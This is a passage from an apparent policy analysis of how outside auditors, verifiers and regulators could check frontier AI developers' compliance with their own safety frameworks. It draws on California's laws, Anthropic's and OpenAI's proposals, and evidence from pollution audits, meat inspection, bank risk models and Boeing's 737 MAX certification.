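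The researchers studied 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat, randomly choosing 233 for the new arrangement and leaving the other 240 under the old one. At the 233 plants, they assigned auditors at random, so a plant could not pick a lenient one, and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers then did back-checks, repeating the auditors' measurements at some of the plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their reports agreed with the back-checks.

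Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, but the back-checks put the true share at 59 per cent. A suspicious number of readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new arrangement were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. Some auditors worked under both arrangements at the same time, and they reported more honestly at the plants that didn't choose and pay them. The false reports in Gujarat therefore seem to have come mainly from the incentives and not from a few dishonest audit firms.

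The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other plants, a modest drop compared with how widely plants differed. Most of the drop came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as closing a plant, for extreme violators, so these plants had the most to lose from an honest report. The experiment tested all the changes together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

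Paying auditors centrally would be easy to copy for AI. Assigning them at random is harder because it requires a good supply of qualified auditors, and few organisations can evaluate a frontier model. If only three can do the work, each will audit the same developer every few years and may still want to stay on good terms with it.

Back-checks could in some ways work better for AI than for factories. A chimney's emissions change from hour to hour, but a second team can repeat a test on the same saved version of a model, provided the developer is required to keep it. Many clauses in a safety framework don't involve measurement, though. If a committee decided that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk, there is no correct measurement to compare with an auditor's view of that decision. Paying auditors for accuracy could therefore make them careful about test scores without making them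 any less lenient about the company's judgements.

Gujarat's auditors also measured emissions against a limit the state set. The same reforms would make compliance checks on a safety framework more reliable without making the framework stricter.

### Compliance reviews of safety frameworks

Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, set out how an independent outsider might check whether a company follows its own safety framework. For each of several practical questions, such as who should do the review, what evidence the reviewer should see and how much to publish, they offered minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive options. They expected reviews to improve compliance and to reassure people inside and outside the company. They also warned that reviews would cost money and could damage a developer's reputation or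 put its secrets at risk by showing them to more people.

A company could start with the minimalist options and add to them, which makes the design practical while reviews are voluntary. The weakness is that the company also decides when to stop. A developer that picks its reviewer, limits the reviewer's evidence and keeps the findings private can truthfully say it has had a third-party review, even if the public learns very little from it.

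Reviewers also have to decide how to treat vague commitments. If a framework promises "appropriate" safeguards, a reviewer could pass the developer for having some safeguards, or report that the clause is too vague to check. Reporting the problem is more useful, because a regulator could then require clearer wording before it next approves the framework.

### Private regulators and liability insurers

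In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a professor who works on legal and regulatory design, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a much bigger job for private bodies. In their model, the government sets the outcomes. An outcome can be a number, such as how often a bank approves fraudulent transactions, or a principle, such as a reasonably low accident rate for self-driving cars. Private regulators apply for licences by showing that their methods achieve the outcome. Companies must buy the services of a licensed regulator, which can write requirements, monitor compliance and punish violations.

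Hadfield and Clark hoped that competition among licensed regulators would produce better tools, such as software that continuously samples a bank's transactions. Each regulator would both review the content of a company's rules and check that the company follows them, with the outcome set by the government as the external standard.

The government has to be able to tell when a private regulator is failing. It can count crashes, but if a catastrophe has not yet happened, a strict regulator and a lax one will have the same clean record for years. Developers will quickly learn which one is easier to satisfy. Hadfield and Clark expected governments to make rules that protect the integrity of the market. They accepted that their model would not work in all circumstances, and the rare harms that safety frameworks address look like one of its harder cases.

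AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that in most current versions of this idea, developers would choose and pay whoever certifies them. It proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risks loses money on claims, so it has a reason to inspect properly and charge careless developers more.

The trouble is that every policy has a limit. Suppose a developer must carry $1 billion of cover, and each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that does $100 billion of damage. The yearly expected losses are:

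Insurer: 0.001 × $1 billion = $1 million

Everyone together: 0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million

A safeguard that removed this risk for $20 million a year would be a bargain for the public, but requiring it would save the insurer only $1 million. The insurer would also have to estimate a probability that experts disagree about enormously. Insurance should work better for smaller, more frequent harms, such as cleanup costs after an agent hacks another company. For catastrophes, an insurer cannot replace an auditor who reports to the state.

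### California's laws on verifiers and auditors

California's 2025 law nearly required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement to meet objections, according to the California Assembly analysis. Developers in the state therefore had to comply with their frameworks, but no outside check was compulsory. Illinois does require audits. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that regulate the people who might do the checking in California.

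California's Senate Bill 813 concerns independent verification organisations, which are bodies with expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) says the state's Government Operations Agency must set up the process for designating and regulating them by 1 January 2028. The agency must also convene working groups to identify standards, and each designated organisation must report to the agency and the Legislature every year. A California Senate press release calls the framework voluntary.

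An earlier version gave developers a reason to volunteer. If someone sued a developer over an injury caused by a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the claimant proved otherwise. The final law omits this presumption, which would have rewarded developers for finding the most lenient certifier. According to a separate California Assembly analysis, another draft would have had a new commission write two sets of standards, one to test whether a system met California's legal requirements and the other to test whether it went substantially beyond them. Connecticut's pilot scheme keeps the link to lawsuits. The state can approve up to five verification organisations, whose certificates will help a company in court without fully protecting it.

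Assembly Bill 1405 covers AI auditors more generally. The agency must open a public register by 1 January 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may sell or conduct the audits the law covers. Auditors may not audit a company if they have a financial or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. The agency can remove an auditor who breaks the rules from the register and refer the case to the state attorney general.

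Legislators weakened one of these protections before passing the law. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that an earlier text barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The enacted law bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor could therefore write a favourable report and apply for a job at the company as soon as the audit is finished.

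Neither law adopts the main reforms from Gujarat. A developer can still choose and pay its own auditor, and nobody has to repeat the auditor's tests.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI asked California to do

On 18 September Newsom moved the deadlines forward in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The agency now has until 1 May 2027 to publish criteria for verification organisations and until 1 December 2027 to complete its first steps on auditors. Newsom also told the agency to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws by 16 November, and to consider placing verifiers inside developers' offices, a compulsory "kill switch" for shutting models down, and a wider definition of the incidents that developers must report.

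The order's remaining question was whether outsiders should verify safety frameworks and risk assessments against standards that a verification organisation had "determined to be adequate". This would go beyond a compliance check, but a private body would decide what counted as adequate. If developers could choose their verifier, they could also choose the standard they had to meet.

Anthropic answered in a letter dated 15 October. Infobae's *Anthropic pidió a California que los tribunales puedan suspender modelos de IA* (2026) describes Anthropic's plan for assessors. Developers would pay into a state-run fund instead of paying assessors directly. Officials would rate assessors on criteria such as the rigor of their reasoning and their record of detecting risks. The state could then require each developer to use at least one highly rated assessor, or assign one by lottery or rotation. Assessors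 would get roughly the access that banks give their external auditors, with limits for sensitive customer data and for technical details unrelated to risk.

This is close to the Gujarat design. Rating assessors by their record could partly replace the back-checks. But a record of detecting risks is hard to judge when most risks never lead to harm, so an assessor who raised many alarms might look better than one who was usually right.

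OpenAI replied on 20 October and asked California to separate two kinds of review, according to *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ*, a Russian comparison of the two submissions. A technical assessment would examine the evidence that a model is safe and test whether its safeguards work. A compliance audit would check whether the developer had followed its published rules and legal duties. OpenAI suggested annual audits, and technical assessments whenever serious risks arose during training, testing or internal use. It also wanted the state to develop common evaluation standards with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency.

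Separating compliance audits from technical assessments is useful because the two can reach opposite results. The developer whose committee decided that a doubling of research speed was not "substantial" would pass a compliance audit, but a technical assessment might find that its model was dangerous without stronger safeguards. Together, these results would give a regulator the evidence it needs to demand a better threshold. But the separation could also hide the problem if the two reviewers never compare their findings or nobody has authority to act on a conflict between them.

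The companies disagreed most about who may halt a model. Anthropic proposed that assessors report serious risks to the attorney general. If the attorney general concluded that a developer's models posed an imminent risk of catastrophic harm, the state could ask a court to suspend their release, internal use or further development. OpenAI proposed requiring developers to build shutdown mechanisms and use them when a threat appears, but did not propose letting the government block a model. Its approach depends on the developer recognising the danger and being willing to accept the consequences of stopping.

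Accounts of Anthropic's position on kill switches differ. CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI* reports that the company opposed requiring developers to build switches that turn off an entire model. According to Infobae, Anthropic said every frontier developer should be able to stop its models quickly, but that a law focused only on this could create false reassurance. In both accounts, it preferred narrower measures in most cases, such as disabling one agent. OpenAI similarly said the right response might be to stop training or cut off an agent's network access. It added that a developer can't always switch off copies of a model whose weights it has released, because other people run them.

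### Anthropic's draft federal bill

The federal bill that Anthropic has circulated in Congress is weaker on some of these points. According to Baker Botts, registered evaluators would have to review each developer regularly and report certain imminent risks to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department could seek a halt only for a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model, and the bill would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

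In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that these limits were far too high. The Hugging Face attack would not have reached them. He also thought that the government would often be able to see inside a developer only through an evaluator the developer had picked. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said that the company was still considering how to prevent "evaluator shopping" and that the draft left out some things it would like to see. He defended a meaningful standard of proof because officials could abuse a power to halt models, but agreed that the standard shouldn't be so high that nobody ever used the power.

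Their main disagreement is about timing. Cimino wanted a court to act quickly in an emergency, as courts already can with urgent workplace dangers. Mowshowitz wanted officials to stop the model first and argue in court afterwards, because losing control of a model might be impossible to undo. A company that wins its case after a wrongful halt has lost some days of revenue, but if a halt comes too late, a court order may be useless. This favours acting first for the gravest dangers, provided the company can get a hearing within days. The argument is weaker when the official giving the order might want to punish the company for political reasons.

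### California's November recommendations

The Government Operations Agency published its report on 16 November, after consulting the state's emergency services office and four outside experts, including Hadfield. It recommended that the state, rather than companies, set baseline standards for all AI developers, and that developers undergo independent testing at every stage from training to deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). State-set standards would largely answer the worry about the September order, because a private verifier would no longer choose the standard it used to judge a framework.

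Verification organisations would turn California's standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The verifiers would still have considerable influence, because an easy test can make a demanding standard easy to meet.

The state would license these organisations and could revoke the licence of any that lacked independence or expertise. The report was more cautious about who hires them, and recommended only that California consider having officials assign the work. CalMatters also lists several changes that would make breaches easier to detect. Developers would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, down from 15 days, and whistleblower protections would extend to contractors and former employees. Another proposal, to fund a public computing service with a surcharge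 on auditors' fees, seems less helpful. The surcharge would make auditing more expensive, giving a developer that could decide how much auditing to buy a reason to buy less.

The report sided with those who want officials to act before a court reviews the case. Officials could order an immediate shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that humans would lose control. The order would apply while a court reviewed it, although the developer could ask the court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed.

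None of this is binding. Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) notes that legislators could introduce bills from 7 December and that Newsom, who presented the plan in Washington as a template for federal law, has a mixed record on AI regulation. He vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, then signed the 2025 law.

### How large a fine has to be

An auditor's report changes little if breaking the rules is still profitable. In the simplest model of deterrence, a company weighs the gain from a breach against the expected penalty, which is the chance of detection times the fine.

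California's 2025 law caps the fine for a violation at $1 million, while the EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the EU's maximum is $1.5 billion, or about eleven days' revenue, while California's is about ten minutes' revenue.

Suppose that this company's framework requires a month of further safety testing before it releases a new model, and that the delay would cost it $200 million in profit. If it skips the tests, there is a 1 in 4 chance that someone will find out. Its expected penalty is then:

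With the $1 million cap: 0.25 × $1 million = $250,000

With a fine of 3 per cent: 0.25 × $1.5 billion = $375 million

A company that cared only about money would skip the tests under the cap and run them under the larger fine. Better auditing couldn't change its choice under the cap, because even if detection were certain, the company would lose $1 million and keep $200 million. At a 1 in 4 chance of detection, the state would have to prove 800 separate violations to remove the gain. With the larger fine, the company would run the tests as long as the chance of detection was above about 13 per cent. Spending money on independent auditors therefore makes much more sense where fines are high.

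The 3 per cent is a maximum. If regulators usually imposed a tenth of it, the expected penalty would be $37.5 million and the company would again skip the tests. The calculation also leaves out lost customers, lawsuits and objections from the company's own staff. These pressures may explain why companies often obey rules that carry small fines. Larger fines would also give companies more reason to write a lax framework, unless someone reviews its content.

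### Why an order to stop may matter more

A court order can deter a breach more strongly than a fine can. Suppose the model in the example brings in a quarter of the company's revenue, or $12.5 billion a year. Each day offline would cost about $34 million in sales, so a halt of six or seven weeks would cost as much as the maximum 3 per cent fine. The loss would continue until the company complied, so it would have a reason to finish the missing tests quickly.

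For severe risks, though, removing the danger matters more than imposing a cost on the company. An order to stop running the model removes the danger if it comes in time, whereas a company can pay a fine and keep the model running. A fine after a catastrophe would do little to help the victims, and the company might not have enough money left to pay it.

The halt powers in Anthropic's letter, its draft bill and California's report all depend on evidence of serious, usually imminent, danger. A developer that skips a required test has clearly broken its framework, but without the test results officials may be unable to show that the model is dangerous. They could then only impose the fine, which is trivial under California's cap.

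A legislature could close this gap with a narrower power, letting a court order the developer to hold back the release, or suspend the model's use, until the developer had done what its framework required. The state would have to prove only the breach, which an auditor can usually document, and the judge would not have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. If the developer had skipped a required test, for example, it could end the order by running the test. For a trivial breach, such as a report published two days late, the judge could refuse the order and leave the matter to a fine.

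But if the framework never required the test, there would be no breach, and officials would again have to prove the model was dangerous before they could stop it.

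## Results in banking, aviation, food safety and pollution control

Firms in several older industries have written their own rules under a public standard for long enough that researchers and official inquiries have studied the results. These range from a modest fall in pollution to two plane crashes that killed 346 people.

### Pollution plans in fourteen American states

The Massachusetts planning law for toxic chemicals was one of fourteen that took effect in American states in the early 1990s. These laws let each plant choose its own goals and methods.

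Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants in these states and elsewhere. She compared the change in releases at plants that had to plan with the change at plants that didn't. Plants under the laws cut their total releases by more and were more likely to change their processes to produce less waste.

Coglianese and Nash report in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that an earlier version of her results put the extra reduction at nearly 60,000 pounds of chemicals per plant. Later summaries usually give the difference as about 30 per cent, detectable only for about the first six years after a state passed its law. A plausible reason for the fading is that plants find the cheap savings, such as a wasted solvent, when they make their first plan, and have less to find in later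 ones. Many experts at the conference that Coglianese and Nash summarised thought that the biggest improvements need large capital investments, which a duty to plan is unlikely to produce on its own.

States did not adopt these laws at random, so a state that passed one may also have had tougher inspectors or greener voters. The data also rely on plants' own estimates of their releases, which they report to a federal inventory. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, another study of state programmes, notes that closer monitoring could push reported releases up or down, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. Plants also stop reporting a chemical once they use less than a threshold amount. In a separate 2008 paper, Bennear estimated that this could account for up to 40 per cent of the apparent fall in releases in Massachusetts. If the law had failed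 completely, reported releases would have stayed flat and the state could have noticed, but a partial failure would have been easy to miss.

Comparing firms only with their own past can mislead even more. More than 300 metal-finishing firms joined a voluntary federal programme in 1998 and could show large improvements since 1992, but Jason Scott Johnston found that many of the improvements came before the programme started. An AI law could likewise get undeserved credit if officials counted safeguards that developers had already adopted.

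Coglianese and Nash concluded that such strategies deserve more use but are unlikely to be reliable enough to be society's main method of environmental protection. Bennear's study seems to support the same conclusion. Requiring a firm to plan can do some good even when nobody reviews how ambitious the plan is, provided that some of what the firm finds also saves it money.

### Contamination limits in meat and poultry plants

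American meat plants must follow a method called hazard analysis and critical control points, or HACCP. A plant identifies the steps at which contamination could enter or spread, such as chilling the carcasses, and sets a limit for each, such as a maximum temperature. It then monitors each step and records what it does when a reading exceeds the limit. The Department of Agriculture applied the method to large plants in January 1998 and to smaller ones over the next two years. Each plant chooses its own control points and limits without prior approval.

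The same regulation added a test of results, in which government inspectors took samples and checked them for Salmonella. Broadly, a plant failed if its samples were positive more often than the pre-reform national average, which was 20 per cent for young chickens. This gave inspectors a sign of failure that did not depend on the plant's paperwork.

In the department's tests, the share of positive chicken samples fell to about 9 per cent in 2000, then rose to about 16 per cent in 2005, although the plants still had their plans. In 2006 the department began concentrating its tests on the worst-performing plants. In 2008, the year it began publishing their names, the rate was about 7 per cent. The timing suggests that attention from the regulator mattered as much as the plans did, but the department did not sample American chicken at random, and its choice of which plants to test affected the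 figures.

The evidence on illness is mixed. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, compared infections in 2004 with those in 1996–1998. Infections with the most notorious strain of E. coli fell by 42 per cent and Campylobacter infections by 31 per cent, but Salmonella infections fell by only 8 per cent. People also catch Salmonella from eggs and vegetables, which these plants do not handle. Every plant came under the regulation within two years, so researchers have no similar American plants outside it for comparison.

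A 2001 court ruling weakened the limit on Salmonella contamination. Supreme Beef, a ground-beef processor in Texas, failed three rounds of Salmonella tests. In the first, 47 per cent of its samples were positive, against a limit of 7.5 per cent. The Department of Agriculture moved to withdraw its inspectors, which would have closed the plant. The Fifth Circuit ruled that the department could not do this on the basis of the tests alone, because the bacteria might have arrived on the raw meat and so did not prove that the plant was insanitary. Inspectors could still use a failed test as a reason to examine the plant's safety plan. The department proposed in 2024 to ban the sale of raw poultry with certain levels of Salmonella, but withdrew the proposal in April 2025.

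Finding faults also achieves little if nobody acts on them. Inspectors recorded 69 breaches in a year at a Boar's Head meat plant in Virginia, and the plant kept operating. In 2024 Listeria from its products killed ten people.

### Banks' own risk models

Meat plants benefit from a good safety plan because customers avoid firms that have poisoned people. Bank regulators, however, gave banks a direct financial reason to write lenient rules.

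A bank's capital is, roughly, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Under the first international agreement on capital, Basel I of 1988, a bank needed as much capital for a loan to a solid company as for a loan to a shaky one. Basel II, which took effect in 2007, let banks use their own models to estimate the chance that each borrower would default within a year. The regulator's formula, which was the same for every bank, turned that estimate into a capital requirement.

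Supervisors reviewed each model before a bank could use it for this purpose. The bank had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years and that the model's estimates were reasonably accurate. After that, it had to validate the model every year and adjust it if defaults did not match the predictions. This process went wrong even though it is one of the fullest examples of content review in any industry.

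*The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) uses the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million. Of the 1,603 banks in the sample, 45 adopted the new method, in which a bank's own risk models help set its capital requirements. These 45 held about half the loans. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, so for several years the same bank had some loans under its own models and others still under fixed requirements. The bank estimated default risk for both groups, but the estimates affected its capital requirements only for the loans under its own models.

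This allowed an unusually clean comparison. Suppose a manufacturer has loans from two banks, one in an approved portfolio and the other still waiting for approval. Both banks estimate the chance that the manufacturer will default in the same year, so their estimates should be close. Behn and colleagues found that estimates were 22 to 29 per cent lower for loans in approved portfolios, where the estimates determined the capital requirement.

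The banks also underestimated defaults in the approved portfolios in every year from 2008 to 2012. In the portfolios still waiting for approval, the same banks' predictions were about right in 2008 and slightly too high afterwards, which suggests that a recession was not the cause.

The gap was widest for the loans that looked safest. For the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, banks predicted that 0.06 per cent of borrowers would default, and 0.53 per cent did. On an unsecured loan of €1 million in this group, the average capital requirement was:

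With the bank's estimate: €19,000

With the actual default rate: €61,000

Banks had the most to gain at this end of the scale, where a small reduction in an estimate saves the most capital. Banks with little spare capital also reported lower estimates for the same borrower than better-capitalised banks did. Behn and colleagues calculated that using actual default rates would have raised the capital requirement for the unsecured part of the approved portfolios by €34.7 billion, or 76 per cent.

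Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud, but they think interest rates show that the banks knew more than they reported. The banks reported to the supervisor that loans in the approved portfolios were safer than the others, yet charged an average of 8.8 per cent interest on them, compared with 7.9 per cent on the others. The difference remained when Behn and colleagues compared loans to the same firm. They accept that competition may explain some of the low risk estimates. When banks compete for a borrower, the one whose model gives the lowest estimate of the borrower's risk tends to win the business, so its estimate will often be too low even if every bank reports honestly.

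Interest rates were probably the best available warning, but supervisors did not see them. Supervisors also checked hundreds of models separately, so each check covered too few defaults to reveal much. A drop in the banks' estimates for existing loans when a portfolio gained approval would have attracted attention, but the estimates did not drop. The problem was worse in new loans, where supervisors had no earlier figure for comparison.

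The study can't show whether the reform made society worse off, because the banks using their own models also lent more, and some of that lending may have been valuable. It covers one country in a turbulent period, though it cites three other papers that confirm its findings in different settings.

### A floor under the models

Regulators responded by limiting how much a bank could gain from its models. The Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the Basel Committee of banking supervisors, acknowledges in a summary that banks have an incentive to minimise risk weights, which determine how much capital each asset needs. BaFin, the German supervisor, writes more bluntly in *Finalisation of the Basel III reform agenda* that banks too often used internal models to optimise their capital requirements.

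In December 2017 the Committee's oversight body agreed on an "output floor". A bank must calculate its risk-weighted assets using both its own models and the supervisors' standard method. If the models give less than 72.5 per cent of the standard figure, the bank must use 72.5 per cent of that figure. The Bundesbank's *Basel III reform* points out that this caps the reduction from using models at 27.5 per cent.

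Suppose that the standard method gives €100 billion and the bank's models give €50 billion. With a requirement of 8 per cent, the bank needs:

Without the floor: 0.08 × €50 billion = €4 billion

With the floor: 0.08 × €72.5 billion = €5.8 billion

The floor binds the bank's internal rule from outside without requiring a supervisor to find the error in the model. It is also crude, because a bank whose loans really are very safe has to hold as much capital as one whose model is wrong. A bank above the floor can still underestimate its risks. The floor applies to the bank's total, so a cautious estimate in one portfolio can offset a lenient one in another. The floor's accuracy depends on the standard method, which BaFin says the Committee also had to correct.

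The Committee went further with some assets that rarely default, because banks cannot model them reliably. It either withdrew permission to use internal models for these assets or restricted the estimates that banks could make.

The level of the floor was a political compromise. Disagreement over it delayed the whole agreement by a year, according to Euromoney's *Banks breathe a little sigh of relief as Basel III is completed*. The 2017 plan, described in BaFin's *Basel III global framework*, was to phase in the floor over five years from January 2022. The European Union began only in 2025, with a floor of 50 per cent that should reach the full level in 2030, more than twenty years after the first German banks began using their models.

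### Boeing's delegated inspectors

Bank supervisors had defaults to count, but aircraft designers and regulators have to assess types of failure that may never have happened. Their task is closer to that of an AI developer assessing a model.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires that any catastrophic failure be "extremely improbable", which it interprets in its guidance as a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. A less serious failure is allowed to be much more likely. The manufacturer analyses how serious each failure would be, and this analysis determines how much protection the system needs.

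The FAA has never had enough staff to check every part of a new aircraft, so it relies on manufacturers' employees to do some of the checking. Under an arrangement Boeing adopted in 2009, the company chose and managed these employees itself. Boeing had about 1,500 of them, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. The FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing at the start of the project, and had delegated 79 of 91 by late 2016.

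The aircraft had new software, known as MCAS, that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down. In the final design, a single faulty sensor could trigger it. Boeing classed a false activation as less than catastrophic because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic. The House transportation committee's final report, published in September 2020, found that four of the employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew about this test and did not tell the agency.

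Boeing had a strong commercial reason to treat the software as routine. It was competing with a new Airbus model and wanted airlines to be able to move pilots to the MAX without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if that training proved necessary.

Another warning came in November 2016, when Boeing surveyed the employees who worked on the FAA's behalf. Of those who responded, 39 per cent reported undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The House committee got the survey from a whistleblower.

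A 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 after its flight-control software, MCAS, repeatedly pushed the nose down. That December, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing revised the software, and a second one crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019. The FAA waited too long despite having its own estimate of the danger. This weakens the usual defence of reviewing rules after an accident, which is that the regulator will then know what to do.

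The inquiries disagreed about delegation itself. The House committee thought it gave Boeing's employees a conflict of interest and found that FAA managers had overruled their own experts at Boeing's request. An international panel of aviation regulators found that the FAA had not known enough about how MCAS worked. But a committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was sound and should continue. The inquiries studied one disaster in depth, so they could not establish how many faults Boeing's employees had caught in other aircraft or whether FAA staff working alone would have caught this one. Fatal airline crashes had become very rare under the delegation system.

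Congress kept delegation but reformed it in December 2020 through the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must approve the individual employees who work on its behalf, and managers who interfere with them face penalties. Manufacturers must disclose more about safety-critical systems. Before the FAA delegates approval of a novel design, it must also review the assumptions about how pilots will respond. That last provision addresses the actual mistake, because the classification of MCAS depended on the four-second assumption.

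The employees' independence is harder to secure. An expert panel set up under the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reduced opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions on pay and layoffs.

### Which conditions mattered

| Case | Outcome that could reveal a weak rule | Who measured it | What the firm gained from a weak rule |
|---|---|---|---|
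| Pollution plans | Chemicals released | The plants | Some savings on planning |
| Meat and poultry | Salmonella in samples | Government inspectors | Lower costs, at some risk to its reputation |
| Bank models | Borrowers defaulting | Banks, with supervisors checking models separately | Less capital for the same loan |
| Aircraft certification | Crashes, which came too late | Nobody in advance; Boeing tested pilots' reactions | Quicker approval and cheaper pilot training |

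A measurable outcome helps, but the German banks had one and the underestimates continued for at least five years. It seems to matter more whether someone independent collects the measurements and compares them across firms. The Salmonella tests did this, and the random back-checks of auditors in Gujarat did it better. Behn and colleagues could find the banks' errors because they looked at all the loans together, which no supervisor checking a single model could do.

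Inspectors' skill probably matters less than their numbers and the information they receive. The supervisors in Germany and the engineers at the FAA were experts, but they missed problems because they had too much to review and because the firms held the most revealing facts. The banks had the interest rates, and Boeing had a simulator result. Greater expertise might have prompted the regulators to ask for these facts. At Boar's Head, though, inspectors found the problems and lacked only the authority or the will to stop production.

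When nobody is checking closely, how a firm writes its rules probably depends mostly on how well its interests match the public's. Plants' pollution plans did some good because preventing waste can save money. Banks with the least spare capital produced the lowest risk estimates. But a shared interest in avoiding disaster is not enough. The MAX crashes cost Boeing more than $20 billion, far more than a second sensor or better pilot training would have. The company had a strong long-term interest in getting the classification right, but its managers were under pressure to meet a delivery schedule.

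Most of these conditions are less favourable in frontier AI. Classing a model below a threshold saves a developer money immediately, as a low default estimate did for a bank. The worst outcomes are too rare for anyone to estimate their frequency from past cases, so a developer's judgement about them is more like Boeing's classification of MCAS than a bank's forecast of defaults. Developers also compete over release dates and hold most of the test results.

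Two differences would help an AI regulator. There are so few developers that officials could examine all their assessments together. Officials could also repeat the German comparison deliberately, by giving several developers the same model and asking each to classify it under its own framework. If one company placed the model below a threshold and its competitors placed it above, the regulator would know which assessment to investigate. This test would not catch an error that all the developers shared.

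Officials could also look for an equivalent of the banks' interest rates, such as what a developer tells investors. If it tells them that its new model has transformed its research but tells the regulator that the acceleration is not "substantial", the contradiction would justify asking for the internal measurements. It would prove nothing by itself, because companies exaggerate in their marketing.

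A minimum like Basel's output floor could limit the damage when regulators cannot tell whether an assessment is right. A law could require minimum safeguards for any model above a given size or level of general capability, whatever risk category the developer chose. A good assessment could earn the developer lighter duties, but only down to that minimum. Basel's supervisors could calculate their floor because they already had a standard method for weighing the risk of every loan. No regulator has a comparable method for AI models, so the first minimum would have to be a list of specific safeguards that officials keep up to date.

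## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require large developers of frontier AI to publish a safety framework and follow it, but none of the laws requires minimum safeguards. A developer is covered if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. All three laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control.

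| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Compulsory outside audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty for breaking the framework | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later breaches | $1 million, then $3 million for later breaches |

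Only a state's attorney general can sue for these penalties.

### What California can test

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, requires a framework to describe how the developer approaches ten subjects (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). They include capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased model weights, the use of outside assessors, and risks from models the company uses internally.

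California can seek a penalty if a developer does not publish a "compliant document". The state can therefore review a framework's content, but for little more than completeness. A framework would fail if it omitted internal use, but two weak paragraphs on the subject would probably be enough to pass.

The fourth subject comes closest to requiring good rules. The developer must describe how it reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. But the developer decides what is adequate, and the Act has no penalty for deciding badly. The committee that thought a doubling of research speed was not "substantial" would be safe from penalties as long as it had followed the procedure in its framework.

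Under the duty to comply with the framework, the state can check only whether the developer followed it. The 30-day rule on publishing amendments is similarly limited, because the state cannot reject a weak justification. A developer could raise a threshold on Monday, release a model on Tuesday and explain the change four weeks later. The Act does not make clear which version of the framework binds the developer in the meantime. The attorney general could argue that the published version still applied on Tuesday, so a cautious developer would publish the change before releasing the model.

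The clause on false statements might apply to more of a framework's content. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. If a framework claims its thresholds will catch dangerous models before release, but the company's own tests show that they don't, the attorney general could compare the claim with those results. However, the Act exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and a developer can avoid violating the clause by claiming less.

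The Act also requires large developers to disclose information that a reviewer could use. When a large developer releases a model, it must publish a summary of the risk assessments it made under its framework, the results, and how far outsiders were involved. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use. The Act does not give the Office power to order a better assessment.

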